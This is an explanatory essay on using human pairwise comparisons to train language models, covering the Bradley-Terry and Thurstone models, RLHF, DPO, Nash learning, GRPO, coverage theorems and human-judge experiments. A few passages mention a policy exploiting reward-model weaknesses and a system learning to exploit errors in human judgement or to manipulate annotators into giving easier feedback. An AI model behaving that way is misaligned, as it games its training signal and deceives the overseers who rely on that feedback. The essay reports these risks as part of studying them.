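# Human pairwise comparisons as a training signal for large language models: the theoretical case and its open questions

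## What a pairwise comparison is and what a case for it must show

A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two things is better. In the 1920s psychologists began using such judgements to measure qualities that cannot be measured directly, such as the excellence of handwriting, and statisticians have since applied them to chess players, wines and pork roasts. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now collect pairwise comparisons in bulk. Meta disclosed using more than a million for its Llama 2 model, as Wang, Dong and colleagues note in *HelpSteer2* (2024).

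A language model first learns how people write by training on a huge body of text. It can then produce many fluent answers to a question, some good and some bad, and developers use human judgements to shift it towards the good ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example in which someone asks, "Do you know who the South African president is?" One model answers "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. The preferred answer, from another model, names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source.

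The question is called the prompt, and each answer is a response. Annotators are the people whose judgements developers collect for training. An annotator could report the verdict above as a comparison (the Ramaphosa answer is better) or as two ratings, which score each response separately on a fixed scale, say 2 out of 7 and 6 out of 7. The comparison is ordinal feedback because it gives only the order of the responses. The ratings also give the distance between them, here four points, so they are cardinal feedback.

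In the usual procedure, developers then train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a numerical score, and adjust the language model until its responses score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the policy. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. RLHF does not require comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists ten kinds of feedback it can use, including numerical scores, so the choice of comparisons needs its own justification.

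### From choices to scores

A pile of comparisons is a record of wins and losses, while a reward model has to output numbers. The bridge between them is older than computing. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that people contradict themselves: an observer who judges the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions does not always pick the same one. Thurstone supposed that each specimen produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. If the impressions follow a normal distribution, the share of judgements that A wins fixes the distance between the two typical values $s_A$ and $s_B$:

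$$s_A - s_B = z_{AB}\sqrt{\tau_A^2 + \tau_B^2 - 2\rho\,\tau_A\tau_B}$$

Here $z_{AB}$ is the point on the standard normal curve with that share of the area below it, and $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ are the spreads of the two impressions. The correlation $\rho$ allows for fluctuations that the two impressions share. Thurstone's example is a judge in a generous mood, to whom both specimens look a little better than usual. The simplest version of the law, Case V, assumes equal spreads and no correlation. Turned round, it gives the probability that A beats B, with $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution:

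$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_A - s_B}{\tau\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a different formula in 1952, which Ernst Zermelo had already worked out in the 1920s for chess tournaments. Each item has a positive worth $\pi$, and its chance of winning is its share of the total worth in the pair. With the score $s$ defined as $\log \pi$, this becomes a function of a difference again:

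$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B} = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Most reward models trained on comparisons use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds that A beats B equal A's score minus B's.

Suppose A beats B in 75% of judgements. The odds are 3 to 1, so the score gap is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. Suppose B also beats C 75% of the time. Gaps add, so A's score is about 2.20 above C's. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so the odds that A beats C are 3 × 3, or 9 to 1. The model therefore predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Thurstone's Case V predicts 91% from the same data, and it would take a few thousand judgements of A against C to tell these predictions apart. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, remarks that the two models give very similar results in applications, and Hamilton,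 Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, agree.

The 90% prediction could be wrong. People might prefer A to C only 60% of the time, or might prefer C. Bradley found that the model usually fitted data from food tests well, and that when it failed, one of the products often had some characteristic that the others lacked. These results don't show whether the model fits people's choices between chatbot answers equally well.

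To fit scores to data, developers minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores account for the recorded choices. For a prompt $x$ with winning response $y_w$ and losing response $y_l$, the logistic loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Take 100 judgements of A against B, of which A wins 75. If the two scores are equal, each judgement costs $\log 2$, about 0.69. With a gap of 1.10 in A's favour, each of the 75 wins costs 0.29 and each of the 25 defeats costs 1.39, for an average of 0.56. No other gap does better. A gap of 3 brings the average up to 0.80, worse than equal scores, because every defeat now costs 3.05. The loss therefore penalises overconfidence as well as getting the order wrong, and its minimum sits at the gap that reproduces the observed 75%.

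Thurstone had repeated judgements in mind, but developers rarely have 100 judgements of one pair. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used three to five annotators per pair, and many datasets have one. If A wins its only comparison with B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, without limit. In practice, the scores are restrained because one network must score thousands of other responses with the same parameters, and because training stops at some point. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes the theoretical justification for the model as underexplored, particularly where comparisons are this sparse.

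### What comparisons leave open

Adding 5 to the scores of both A and B leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the loss also stay the same. Comparisons therefore determine the differences between scores, but not their overall level. Thurstone already treated the zero point of the scale as arbitrary. This is harmless in a taste test, because the analyst can set one product's score to zero and measure the rest from there, as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the products (A with B, B with C and so on).

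With language models the chain breaks. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so no sequence of comparisons leads from an answer about South Africa to a poem about roses. Each prompt keeps a free constant of its own. As Wang and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer2*, one can add any function of the prompt to a Bradley-Terry reward and get an equivalent reward:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

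The term $c(x)$ is a prompt-specific shift, so it does not affect which of several responses to one prompt scores highest. It does matter when responses to many prompts are pooled and only the highest-scoring ones are kept, for instance to build a training set. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, trained matched reward models with and without a loss term that ties each prompt's average score to its average human rating. In the larger of their two model sizes, the version without the term was slightly more accurate on pairs but worse at selecting from a mixed pool. It ordered responses to the same prompt correctly 76.1% of the time, against 75.3% for the version with the term, but when it selected the top 30% of the pool, its picks had an average rating 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

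### Three choices that are easily confused

"Training on comparisons" can refer to what the annotator sees, what the developers record, or the loss they train with. Developers can show the annotator two responses side by side or one at a time, record only the winner or something more detailed, and define the loss on pairs of responses or on single ones. Each choice can be made independently, although they look like one decision because the textbook version of RLHF uses comparisons for all three.

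Annotators can see two responses together and still rate each one separately. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), they see a prompt with two responses and rate each from 1 to 5. HelpSteer2 uses a similar method to collect training data. Annotators for the original dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), rated each response independently of the others. For HelpSteer2, one annotator rates both responses to a prompt in sequence, because an early analysis suggested that this gives better calibrated scores. The reward model then learns by regression, with the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings as the loss. The annotator can compare the two responses, but the data don't record a winner, and the loss is computed for each response separately.

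Developers can collect ratings one response at a time and keep only which response scored higher. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) do this in *Peering Through Preferences*, where a 5 for one response and a 4 for another become a win for the first. Developers who record only winners don't have to train with a pairwise loss, since they could train a classifier that reads a single response and predicts "won" or "lost". They do need a rule for when close scores count as a win. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and various chatbots, participants rated responses by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" over a hidden scale from 1 to 100, as *PRISM-X* (2026) describes. Some participants received identical responses and still scored them differently, so *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) suggests requiring a margin of 5 to 10 points before one response counts as the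 winner. The question about the South African president comes from PRISM, so that example of a pairwise preference also began as slider positions.

*Training with a pairwise loss.* Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study a method that keeps the numerical ratings, however the developers obtained them, and fits the differences between them. For two responses $y$ and $y'$ to one prompt, with ratings $h$ and $h'$, the loss is

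$$\big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big) - (h - h')\big]^2$$

Pairing here is what they call an "algorithmic choice". No one needs to have seen the two responses together, and the ratings are kept. Ordinary regression on the same ratings would use the squared error $[r(x,y) - h]^2$ for each response separately.

The distinction matters because evidence for one of these choices is easily mistaken for evidence for another. HelpSteer2-Preference makes it possible to tell them apart. Its annotators rated both responses on a five-point scale, then said which they preferred and by how much. When the two responses had the same helpfulness score, the annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. The same annotators saw the same responses for both questions, and no training loss was involved, so the extra detail came from the form of the question. Some of it may be chance, because the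 form had no "equally good" option, and three people choosing at random between the two "slightly better" options would all agree a quarter of the time. When Wang and colleagues had more than three judgements, they kept the three most similar, which makes chance agreement more likely. They also report that ratings converted into pairs were comparatively poor training data for Bradley-Terry models, which suggests that the benefit did not come from the pairwise loss alone.

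### Why the case is not obvious

In theory, ratings seem better than comparisons. Two ratings show which response scored higher and also give the scores themselves, which can't be recovered from the winner alone. A comparison with two outcomes carries at most one bit of information, while a single rating on a seven-point scale can carry up to 2.8 bits. The number of possible comparisons also grows faster than the number of ratings. Ten responses to a prompt need ten ratings but make 45 pairs, and the HelpSteer team gave this growth as a reason for preferring ratings.

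Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, state the general form of the objection. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, nothing computed from a set of data can carry more information about the truth than the data did. If comparisons were just processed ratings, they could therefore never be more informative than the ratings. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that this argument assumes scores and direct comparisons have the same kind of random error. Experiments on human judges contradict that assumption, so people do not seem to compare two things by silently rating each and subtracting.

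The objection applies when a developer collects or keeps only the winner of each comparison. A developer who stores ratings and trains on them with a pairwise loss has discarded nothing before training, and would need a different argument, one about which errors the loss ignores.

### Four things to establish

*The case must show that people err less when they compare than when they rate.* Their errors can be noise, which averages out over many judgements, or bias, which does not. An annotator who gives everything a high score biases the ratings, but this habit doesn't affect that annotator's comparisons. Comparisons may have their own biases, such as a preference for whichever response comes second. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, but the separate ratings favoured the second response by about as much, so the second responses may have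 been better. Only experiments on human judges can show which method has the smaller error. They should also account for annotators' time, since repeating a quick, noisy judgement may give a more accurate result than making one slow, careful judgement in the same time.

*It must be possible to recover scores from choices.* This is a mathematical question about how many comparisons are enough, which pairs to compare, and what happens when people do not choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The models of Thurstone and of Bradley and Terry estimate how far apart two items' scores are from how inconsistently people choose between them, so they need people to disagree some of the time. If A beats B in every judgement, the data show that A is better but put no upper limit on how much better.

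*The recovered scores must lead to a better policy.* A small average error in the scores does not guarantee this, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy can drift away from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. Much therefore depends on coverage, meaning how well the collected data include the responses a good policy would give. A reward model that has learned to distinguish bad answers from mediocre ones may be little help in distinguishing good answers from excellent ones. The relevant evidence comes from controlled training runs that vary only the form of the feedback. Systems already in use provide less certain evidence.

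*The target must be the one that developers want.* Comparisons could pass every test so far and still recover only what annotators happen to like. An annotator who had not followed South African politics since 2017 might well have preferred the crisp "Jacob Zuma" to a hedged paragraph about Ramaphosa, and a thousand such annotators would only make the wrong score more precise. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a continuing debate over how far human feedback solves the problem of giving a machine the right goal. They warn, among other things, that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgement and may have an incentive to manipulate people into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy.

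## How comparisons are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Comparisons are a kind of data and RLHF is a way of training a model, and either can be used without the other. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) mentions an earlier project, by Böhm and colleagues, that ran RLHF on ratings. They collected human ratings of about 2,500 summaries of news articles, learned a reward from them, and used it to train a summarising model by reinforcement learning. DPO, by contrast, trains on comparisons without reinforcement learning. Neither the success of RLHF nor a weakness of DPO is therefore in itself evidence for or against comparisons.

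### From simulated robots to language models

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to receive more reward. The reward is often hard to define. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. People recognise a well-scrambled egg, but it is unclear how to calculate a reward for one from the robot's sensor readings.

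Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern method to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring the goal from relative judgements. They called this preference-based reinforcement learning, and the name RLHF came about a decade later. Early systems handled small problems and relied on features that programmers chose by hand. Christiano and colleagues replaced these features with neural networks and applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, that the clips were equally good, or that they could not compare them. Each judgement took three to five seconds. As judgements accumulated, the system kept refitting the reward network to them and training the program on the latest version of the reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot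 to do a backflip.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons partly because people found them easier to give in some tasks. They also tested other training targets. Comparisons don't determine the reward's overall level, so the researchers shifted its average to zero.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Labellers chose the best of four continuations of a text, which spread the effort of reading the beginning over more options. After training on 5,000 such choices, the model wrote in the desired style well enough that people preferred it to the original 86% of the time. Summarising worked less well. After 60,000 choices, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues explain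 in a footnote that people had struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a model trained using these comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. ChatGPT and its predecessor InstructGPT were trained with the same general method.

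### The steps, and the penalty for drifting

Developers start from a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. They sample several responses to each prompt and ask annotators to compare them. Next they fit a reward model with the logistic loss, usually by taking a copy of the language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. Finally, they adjust the policy to raise its expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

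$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is called the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

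$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The penalty is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the model usually receives the reward once, at the end of a response, while the penalty accumulates over the response's tokens, the word fragments that the model writes one at a time.

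Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to preserve some variety in the policy's responses and to keep them similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more trustworthy. Ziegler and colleagues also needed the penalty to keep the text coherent, because their labellers judged only style.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each of them half the time, A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, and $\beta$ is 1. A policy that always gives A has an average reward of 2 and a penalty of $\log 2$, about 0.69, for a total of 1.31. A policy that stays at 50/50 has no penalty, so its total is its average reward of 1.50. The best policy gives A about 73% of the time, with an average reward of 1.73 and a penalty of 0.11, for a total of 1.62.

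### Why the level of the reward drops out

The 73% comes from a general formula. For a single prompt, one can write the objective as one average over the policy's responses and move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

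The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it need not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, so the best it can do is make the KL divergence zero, which happens only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimal policy therefore takes each response's reference probability, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales the results to sum to one.

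With $\beta = 1$ and equal reference probabilities, rewards of 2 and 1 give A a share of $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 73%. Rewards of 12 and 11 give it $e^{12}/(e^{12}+e^{11})$. The extra 10 multiplies the top and the bottom by $e^{10}$, so the split is again 73/27. The same happens with any prompt-specific shift $c(x)$, because $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ appears in every term and cancels. The ratio of two responses shows what is left:

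$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

The optimal policy depends only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt, which the Bradley-Terry model recovers from comparisons. If comparisons give the right differences, they therefore determine the same optimal policy as the full rewards would. The constant missing from each prompt's rewards, which hampered selection from a mixed pool of prompts, has no effect here.

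The formula assumes that the policy can set its probabilities for each prompt independently. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so improving its responses to one prompt may worsen its responses to another. The shift is still harmless, because it adds the same amount to the objective whatever the policy does. But training must now weigh gains on some prompts against losses on others, so the reward differences must be on a common scale, which the order of the responses does not determine. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that under such a constraint, even unlimited, error-free comparisons can leave a policy far from the best one. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. These trade-offs and the strength of people's preferences need separate treatment.

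### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read the formula for the optimal policy backwards. If every reward determines an optimal policy, one can ask which reward a given policy is optimal for. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ looks like an obstacle, since computing it would mean summing over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is a prompt-specific shift and cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. What remains, with the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$, is an implied score for each response:

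$$s_\pi(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Putting this score into the logistic loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(s_\pi(x,y_w) - s_\pi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The policy also serves as a reward model. Its score for a response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's current probability and its probability when training began. Each update makes the winner more probable relative to the loser, and the change is larger when the scores put the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 6 billion parameters. It did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding a dialogue, and it was much simpler to run.

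$Z(x)$ cancels only because the loss depends on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Fitting absolute ratings this way would require estimating $Z(x)$ or adding a free constant for every prompt. The cancellation makes training on pairs mathematically convenient, but it has no bearing on whether people judge more accurately when they compare.

The optimal policy also depends strongly on $\beta$. Suppose annotators choose A over B 75% of the time, or odds of 3 to 1. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds by $3^{1/\beta}$. When $\beta = 1$, this factor is 3, so a 50/50 reference becomes 75/25. When $\beta = 0.1$, it is $3^{10}$, or 59,049, and the policy almost never gives B, although a quarter of the judgements favoured it. A small $\beta$ amplifies errors in the estimated reward difference in the same way.

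### Comparisons without a score

Both RLHF with a reward model and DPO assume that each response has a single score. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the comparisons and drop the score. They train a preference model, which reads two responses together and estimates the probability $\mathcal{P}(y\succ y'\mid x)$ that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. They then look for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

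$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Learning from comparisons can be framed as a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and the preferred answer wins. If both players use a policy $\pi^*$ and neither can gain by switching, they are at a Nash equilibrium. Since a policy playing against itself wins half the time, $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against any rival.

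Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with three responses and three types of people. The first type always prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent between the other pairs. Suppose the first type is 32% of the population and the others are 34% each. Response 1 then gets a slightly higher Bradley-Terry score than the others, and a policy that maximises the score gives it every time. The Nash policy gives responses 1 and 2 34% of the time each and response 3 32% of the time. If the first type grows to 34% and the others fall to 33% each, the score-maximising policy switches entirely to response 2, while the Nash policy barely changes.

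The contrast is sharp partly because the score-maximising policy is chosen without a KL penalty. With nearly equal scores and a sizeable $\beta$, ordinary RLHF would stay close to the reference model and might also give all three responses. But the scores still can't represent the cycle, so the variety would come from the reference model rather than from the comparisons.

Nash learning still uses reinforcement learning. In one version, Nash-MD, the policy answers a prompt, a blend of the current and initial policies generates a rival answer, and the reward is the estimated probability that the policy's answer beats the rival. Munos and colleagues prove that this converges to the equilibrium of a version of the game with a KL penalty when the policy is a simple table of probabilities. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves convergence for a related algorithm but notes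 that exact sampling from such blends is difficult in practice.

### Absolute rewards made relative

Some reinforcement learning methods turn any reward into a relative one. The best known is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of $G$ responses and a reward $r_i$ is computed for each. Training then uses

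$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. The rewards can come from a model trained on comparisons, a model trained on ratings, or an automatic check, such as checking the answer to a mathematics problem.

If four responses have ratings of 7, 6, 6 and 1, their mean is 5, and the normalised values are about 0.85, 0.43, 0.43 and −1.71. A response rated 6 gets a positive value in this group and becomes more probable. In a group where the other three responses have a 7, the same 6 gets a negative value and becomes less probable. If all four have a 6, or all four have a 1, their relative values are zero and the prompt contributes only through the KL penalty.

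Subtracting the group's mean reward removes any prompt-specific shift, which doesn't affect the optimal policy. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the overall scale of the reward differences. In a group of two, rewards of 2 and 1 become +1 and −1, but so do rewards of 12 and 2. A prompt whose responses hardly differ can therefore affect the policy update as much as one with a disastrous response.

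A reward model trained on ratings can learn that all the responses to a prompt are poor, which comparisons between them cannot show. GRPO discards this information before updating the policy, because it scores each response relative to the others in its group. This weakens one argument for ratings, though they could still help by measuring the relative sizes of the gaps between responses in a group more accurately.

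### What the data must cover

So far we have assumed exact rewards, but rewards estimated from a limited number of comparisons contain errors, which the policy can exploit. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out when these errors lead to a poor policy. They assume that each response's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features $\phi(x,y)$, and that people choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model. The developer estimates the weights from $n$ comparisons.

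They show that the estimated weights improve steadily with more data, but only in the directions that the comparisons cover. Their example of what can go wrong has four responses and essentially two features. The first feature could be a false claim, which lowers the reward by 1, and the second a polite tone, which raises it by 0.1.

| Response | False | Polite | True reward | Comparisons it appears in |
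|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite falsehood | yes | yes | −0.9 | $n-1$ |
| Blunt falsehood | yes | no | −1.0 | $n$ |
| Blunt truth | no | no | 0 | 1 |
| Polite truth | no | yes | 0.1 | 0 |

All but one of the comparisons are between the two falsehoods. The remaining one is between the blunt falsehood and the blunt truth, and under the Bradley-Terry model the falsehood has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, the best-fitting weights reward false claims. A greedy policy, which always gives the response with the highest estimated reward, then picks a falsehood and loses at least one point. More comparisons of the two falsehoods don't help, since they contain no information about the value of truth. The greedy policy's expected loss therefore stays above 0.1 however large $n$ becomes.

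A pessimistic policy uses the same data but judges each response by its lowest plausible reward, measured here relative to the blunt truth. Only one comparison informs the estimated value of falsehood, so the range of plausible values is wide and its lower end is poor. The value of politeness is estimated precisely, from $n-1$ comparisons. With enough data, the policy therefore ranks the polite truth highest. It can do so even though no annotator saw that response, because the polite truth differs from the blunt truth in the same way as the two falsehoods differ from each other.

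Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's shortfall from the best possible expected reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$C\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\;\cdot\;\Big\|\Sigma_D^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))]-v\big)\Big\|$$

when the data determine all the relevant weights. In this formula $C$ is a constant, $v$ is the baseline's features, and $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest true reward, without a KL penalty. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ records how much the compared responses differed along each feature. The last factor measures coverage: it is small when the comparisons varied the features that set the best policy's responses apart from the baseline, and large when they did not. If it doubles, the same guarantee takes four times as many comparisons. The number $\gamma$ shrinks as the possible gaps between rewards grow, because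 a comparison that almost always goes the same way says little about the size of the gap.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, but real reward models learn their features as they train. For rewards without this form, the error bound that Zhu and colleagues obtain does not shrink to zero with more data. They also study a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward, whereas RLHF includes a KL penalty. They suggest that the penalty substitutes for pessimism in practice by keeping the policy near responses that the data cover.

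### When comparison data suffice

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes that suggestion precise. It puts the estimated rewards directly into the formula for the KL-regularised optimum, with no allowance for uncertainty. The paper also calls this policy greedy, but it is still random and differs from the one that failed in the four-response example. With rewards between 0 and 1, the formula changes each response's probability under the reference model by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. Data that cover the reference model's responses therefore also cover the optimal policy's, to within that factor. Developers can usually get such data by sampling responses from the reference model. The four-response example lacks this coverage if the reference model ever gives the polite truth, which is missing from the data.

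Under these conditions, the number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon$, whereas Zhu and colleagues' bound for the problem without a penalty grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. However, the constant in the $1/\varepsilon$ bound grows very quickly as the penalty weakens. In the Bradley-Terry case it is $6\beta^{-1}e^{2/\beta+1}$, or about 120 for $\beta = 1$ and about 79 billion for $\beta = 0.1$. The theorem explains why a strong penalty can replace pessimism, but its bound is too large to be of much use for training with a weak one.

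Another way to improve coverage is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove that any method restricted to comparisons of the initial model's responses needs, in the worst case, a number of comparisons proportional to $K/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error in the policy's parameters and $K$ grows as coverage worsens. If DPO instead draws each new batch of responses from the current policy, a total proportional to $K\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is enough. For an error of 0.01, the factors multiplying $K$ are 10,000 and about 4.6. Each sufficiently large batch brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch has better coverage. The first batch still has to be large enough to make up for the initial model's poor coverage, and $K$ can grow exponentially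 with that model's distance from the target.

When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time over one trained only on comparisons of the original model's output. Fresh comparisons made no clear difference on the simpler style tasks.

The training method also affects how much coverage is necessary. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents a theorem by Song and colleagues that DPO on a fixed dataset needs data covering all the relevant responses, while reinforcement learning, which samples new responses from the policy, can work with partial coverage. The survey attributes this advantage to exploration, since the policy can find good responses that the dataset lacks. Exploration helps only if the reward model scores those responses correctly, and in ordinary RLHF the reward model is trained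 on the same fixed comparisons. For tasks with many steps, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) warns that learning from judgements of whole attempts may be statistically intractable for some nonlinear objectives.

None of these theorems shows that comparisons are better than ratings. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier work had already reached the $1/\varepsilon$ rate for learners that observe rewards directly. Comparisons match that rate, so recording only the winner need not change how the required amount of data grows with the desired accuracy. An advantage over ratings would have to come from the constants, which depend on how noisy each kind of human judgement is.

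## Experiments on people: is comparing more reliable than rating?

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to find out how noisy scoring and comparing are. They randomly assigned the 100 workers in each experiment to score or to compare. In the distance task, the scoring group estimated the distance in miles between two American cities, such as San Francisco and Austin, for sixteen pairs. The comparing group saw two pairs at a time and picked the one whose cities were further apart. The other tasks were about the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs, the pitch of piano notes, spelling mistakes in paragraphs, the relevance of images to the search query "Internet", and advertising taglines.

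The researchers turned the scores into choices so that they could measure both groups in the same way. A worker who estimated 1,500 miles for one pair of cities and 1,200 for the next counted as choosing the first pair as farther apart. A tie counted as half an error. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so for those two tasks the "error" is how often workers disagreed. In the table, each result for comparing comes before the one for scoring. The table includes the revised figures from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, which also appear in Shah and colleagues' journal version.

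| Task | Error, 2014 | Error, revised | Seconds, 2014 | Seconds, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 / 181 | 98 / 181 |
| Ages | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 / 70 | 31 / 70 |
| Piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 / 134 | 66 / 134 |
| Distances | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 / 305 | 84 / 144 |
| Spelling | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 144 / 525 | 316 / 525 |
| Search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 / 185 | 105 / 185 |
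| Taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 / 342 | 251 / 342 |

Comparing had the lower error in all seven tasks in 2014 and in six in the revised table, where most of the gaps are small. If 50 workers in each group gave ten answers each, these gaps would have a standard error of two to three points. Only the gaps for the circles and the piano notes are clearly larger than that.

The most striking result of 2014 was a 46% error when people scored distances, against 17% when they compared them. In the later table, the scoring error is only 20%, while the comparison error is still 17%. The figure of 144 seconds is also listed under a different task, so some entries in the first table may have been misplaced.

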